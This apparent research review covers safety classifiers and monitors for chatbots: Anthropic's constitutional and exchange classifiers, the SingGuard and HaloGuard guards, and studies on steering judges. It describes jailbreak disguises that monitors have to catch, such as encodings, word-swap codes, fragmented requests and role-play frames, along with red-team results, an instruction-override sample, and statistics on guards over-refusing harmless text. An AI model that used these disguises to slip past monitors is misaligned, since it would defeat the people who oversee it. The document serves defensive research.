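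Checking the original alongside the reworded version limits this damage, but it doesn't help when the monitor misses the harm in the original and the rewriter softens the copy. The decoding instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* address the risk more directly by forbidding any change to the information in an answer. An operator can test whether a rewriter follows such a rule by giving it harmful texts that are already in plain language. If the monitor catches fewer of them after rewording, the rewriter is removing evidence of harm.

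## Can training or added context make monitors depend less on form?

Training and added context can both make monitors depend less on form. Training on transformed text helps most with transformations like those in the training data, and including the question in the monitor's input helps when the answer makes little sense without it. Instructions help less, because they can make a monitor rely more on content but rarely change what it classifies as harmful.

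### Training data written from rules

In January 2025, Anthropic described a way to produce such training data in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its researchers start from a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content in plain English. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The rest is largely automatic:

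1. A model that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests for the items on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs translate these texts, paraphrase them and put them into known jailbreak formats, sometimes several at once.
3. A language model invents further jailbreaks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The researchers train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers.

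Each transformed text keeps the label of its original, so the classifiers train on the same content with the same label in many forms. Variety seems to matter, since the classifiers Anthropic trained with more transformations generally had higher recall at a fixed false positive rate.

Anthropic invited outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a field. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on a prototype, and none got it to answer all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, with a much longer list of harmless content, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. This version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the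 cost of running the chatbot.

The 95% is encouraging because the 5,681 attempts in that test used disguises absent from the training data. However, only the requests were clearly new. The answer classifier did better on this set than on familiar jailbreaks. Anthropic suggests this was because the answers did not necessarily look unusual and because the new jailbreaks more often lowered the quality of the chatbot's answers, which may have made them look suspicious. The test also had no harmless requests in the same disguises, so a classifier that blocked anything resembling a jailbreak would have scored well.

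The system's request classifier tracks form on purpose. Anthropic trained it to block attempts to set up a code with the chatbot or to get an answer that nobody could understand without the question. This is a sensible precaution because the classifier never sees the answer, but it could also block harmless requests, such as one for a secret code between two children.

### Reading the answer together with its question

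Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to reset a router and tells it to say "kettle" instead of "router". The chatbot replies, "Hold the button on the back of the kettle for ten seconds." A monitor that reads only this reply will misinterpret it, however capable it is, because the word swap is explained only in the question.

If an answer a is harmful after question q₁ and harmless after q₂, a monitor that receives only the answer, M(a), must classify it the same way both times and get one wrong. Adding the question as an input, M(q, a), makes it possible to get both right. A capable monitor can, however, decode Base64 without the question.

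*Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's 2026 successor paper, tests this idea with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the question and answer together. Including the question also helps with requests split into harmless-looking fragments. The chatbot often puts the fragments back together at the start of its answer, where the classifier can detect them. Anthropic says the reassembled text often resembles ciphers that the classifier has learned to block, so form still plays a part.

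The table compares the older design with three versions that read questions and answers together. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
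| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The counts of serious jailbreaks are small. Even if the first two systems had been equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have accounted for two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks about a quarter of the time. The two later systems also had low rates, which makes a real improvement more likely, but Anthropic had changed some of the questions and the rewards by then.

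It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from seeing the question. The older system used a small model to check the answers. The exchange classifier used a larger one, which might have caught more disguised answers even without the question. Testing the larger model on the answers alone would separate the effect of model size from the effect of seeing the question.

The last system uses so little compute because its probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For that traffic, the system averages the two scores, which helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

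Anthropic compares this system's refusal rate of 0.050% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. The older design in the table, which refused 0.073%, is a fairer baseline. By that comparison, false alarms fell only modestly, but the system uses far less compute.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the last system and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers in the same programme had also found none for the third system in the table, but outside experts later found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

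Giving a monitor the question can also mislead it. When Lenin and colleagues tested the early guard on matched answers, its verdicts depended mostly on the prompt. Anthropic's exchange classifier refused less real traffic than the older design, so it shows no sign of this problem overall. But alarming questions with harmless answers are probably rare in that traffic, so a test for the problem would need to include many of them.

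### Matched pairs

If every Base64 text in a training set is harmful, a classifier can learn to flag all Base64, whatever it encodes. Matched pairs, in which a harmful text and a harmless one have the same surface form, remove this shortcut.

The keyword measure used by Tasawong and colleagues shows the effect. It depends on log(p(harmful | feature) / p(harmful)). Suppose 35% of all training texts are harmful. If all the Base64 texts are harmful, the ratio is 1/0.35, and Base64 is a strong cue. If 35% of the Base64 texts are harmful, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so Base64 alone does not help predict the label.

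*SingGuard-NSFA*, a family of guards for AI agents that Ant Group released in July 2026, uses pairs of risky and harmless texts with similar surface features throughout its training data. Its developers had 74 language models write these pairs for each of 185 kinds of risk. In one published pair, the risky text is an instruction to ignore the system's rules, and the harmless one is a user's request to ignore an earlier question and change the subject. The developers removed near-duplicates separately among the risky and the harmless texts to avoid deleting the closest pairs.

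On the developers' own test of user requests, the largest SingGuard model had 98.6% recall and 95.3% precision, implying that it flagged about 4% of the harmless requests. On requests adapted from the benchmarks of five other research groups, its recall was 97.6% but its precision fell to 85.8%, which implies that it flagged about a third of the harmless requests. Many of those harmless requests came from tests of attacks on agents, so they may look unusually suspicious, and the strongest competing guard flagged nearly three quarters of them. Still, learning to separate pairs from one source evidently did not carry over fully to texts from other sources.

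The developers compared several versions of their training data, but every version contained pairs, so the experiments don't show how much the pairs contributed.

*HaloGuard 1.0*, which Astroware AI released in July 2026, applies the idea to encodings. It is an open-weight classifier that anyone can download and run. Its developers followed Anthropic's approach of generating training data from written rules, but unlike Anthropic's system, it reads only requests. For each harmful topic, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart with much of the same vocabulary, such as a fire investigator's question about arson. They applied the same encodings, layouts and role-play frames to both.

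Balanced encodings do not teach a guard to decode. HaloGuard's developers acknowledge that they included them only to make common disguises familiar.

### HaloGuard's results by language

The developers first translated only the harmful half of their data. The resulting guard rated the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe, so they translated harmless texts too, covering 46 languages in all. The table shows results for the finished guard at two sizes, 0.8 and 4 billion parameters.

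| Language group | Missed harm, 0.8B | Over-refusal, 0.8B | Missed harm, 4B | Over-refusal, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| European and Semitic | 1.0% | 16.2% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 2.0% | 22.9% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 5.8% | 68.5% | 9.3% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 52.6% |

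(Missed harm is 100% minus recall, and over-refusal is the false positive rate.)

For most groups, over-refusal is close to the English rate or below it, so a foreign script no longer seems to cause many extra false alarms in those groups. The developers interpret these figures more negatively because they compare them with an English rate of 4.3% from a different set of benchmarks, but the English row in the same table is the better comparison.

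The exceptions are the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, where the smaller guard flagged roughly two thirds of harmless requests. Each of these groups may consist of a single language, Hindi and Thai respectively. They are the only languages from these regions in PolyGuardPrompts, and the published averages match the table's rows when each group is weighted by its number of languages in that benchmark, though the developers describe the table as a separate test. Hindi and Thai were also the weakest languages for HaloGuard 2.0, the later guard for answers.

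The cause of the guard's over-refusal in these groups is still unknown. The developers attribute it partly to these groups having the smallest share of harmful examples in the training data, but their own figures contradict this. Harmful texts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where over-refusal is far lower. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to make a guard miss harmful text than flag harmless text.

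Training data is also difficult to check in languages that few models handle well. The developers used a language model to check whether translations kept their harmful intent. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks had found accurate, so the developers turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

### Telling a monitor what to look for

If better instructions were enough, operators could avoid the time and money that training takes. In June 2026, Alloula and colleagues tested this with 13 judges, most of them general chat models and three trained for safety. They gave each judge the same text under different safety policies. For example, a new policy might permit sexual content, or treat even neutral mentions of a sensitive topic as unsafe.

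The researchers measured a judge's steerability as its flip rate, the share of its verdicts that change when one policy replaces another. The ideal rate depends on how many correct verdicts the new policy changes. If it changes 20 out of 100, a perfect judge has a flip rate of 20%. A judge that changed 20 other verdicts instead would have the same rate, so the researchers also checked accuracy under each policy.

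The judges tested by Alloula and colleagues mostly kept to the boundary between safe and unsafe that they had learned in training, whatever the policy said. They had been told to call something safe that they had learned to call unsafe, or the reverse. Zhou, Ye and colleagues made GPT-4o-mini far less vulnerable to an added refusal by using a shorter grading prompt, in which they told it to look for specific and usable harmful content, which it already classed as unsafe. This difference in instructions may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

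Instructions may therefore work better for correcting what a monitor attends to than for changing its standards. If so, they would help more with problems of tone and layout, where the standard stays the same, than they would help a publisher of crime novels who wants a general-purpose judge to accept violent scenes.

The evidence is mixed. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Weng and colleagues in which some judges did adapt to a more lenient definition of harm, though it covered only four judges and one change of definition. Prompts may also change judges' verdicts more easily where training left the line between harmful and acceptable content vague. In Zhang's test of 12 grading prompts, the wording changed many verdicts on copyright but none on harassment.

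Explanations of unfamiliar terms were more useful than new policies. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English prompts containing slang or references from after July 2024, which many of the judges had probably not seen in training. Adding a short explanation of the term raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%, and some smaller models then roughly matched much stronger ones. Explanations from other prompts had little effect, so the improvement came from the content of the explanations and not just the longer prompt.

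Explaining regional terms to the judges did not consistently help on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The researchers think most of the judges could already interpret those terms.

An explanation of slang, like the user's question in Anthropic's exchange classifier, supplies meaning that the text alone does not reveal. The question is available automatically, but somebody has to notice new slang and write the explanation.

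### New disguises, fiction and rare languages

Developers can train only on transformations they think of, and their quality checks may narrow the range further. SingGuard's developers discarded translated texts if their labelling model changed its verdict after translation. This filter removes bad translations, but it also removes good ones that the labelling model misunderstood, which may be the examples a guard most needs. HaloGuard's developers had to skip encoded texts in one check because the checking model could not decode them.

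Training on some forms does not guarantee improvement on others. After Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to score paraphrases alike, the guards changed their verdicts less often when clearly unsafe answers were rewritten in unfamiliar styles, but sometimes more often when clearly safe answers were. A stricter version of Anthropic's test would exclude a whole family of transformations from both classifiers' training, then apply that family to harmful and harmless texts.

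An overall refusal rate doesn't show how often a classifier wrongly refuses unusual but harmless writing. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains harmless verse, and a classifier refuses half of those. Its overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, but people writing poetry would find the chatbot nearly unusable. Anthropic's papers suggest that refusal rates differ by subject. In 2025, its classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and in 2026 its probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than its other classifiers did. Neither paper reports a rate for poetry or fiction.

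HaloGuard's training data could cause false alarms on fiction. When its developers generated harmless examples, they rejected texts told from a perpetrator's point of view, even in a fictional or historical setting, because they regarded such texts as disguised attacks. As a result, most of the murderers' monologues in the training data may be labelled "harmful". The developers also added hand-written examples to reduce false alarms on fiction, but they do not report how well these worked.

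Seven African languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba, make up 8.4% of the training texts, but the table of results by language group has no row for them. The guard often flags harmless requests in Hindi and Thai, which have far more text available for training, so it could flag harmless requests in Yoruba even more often.
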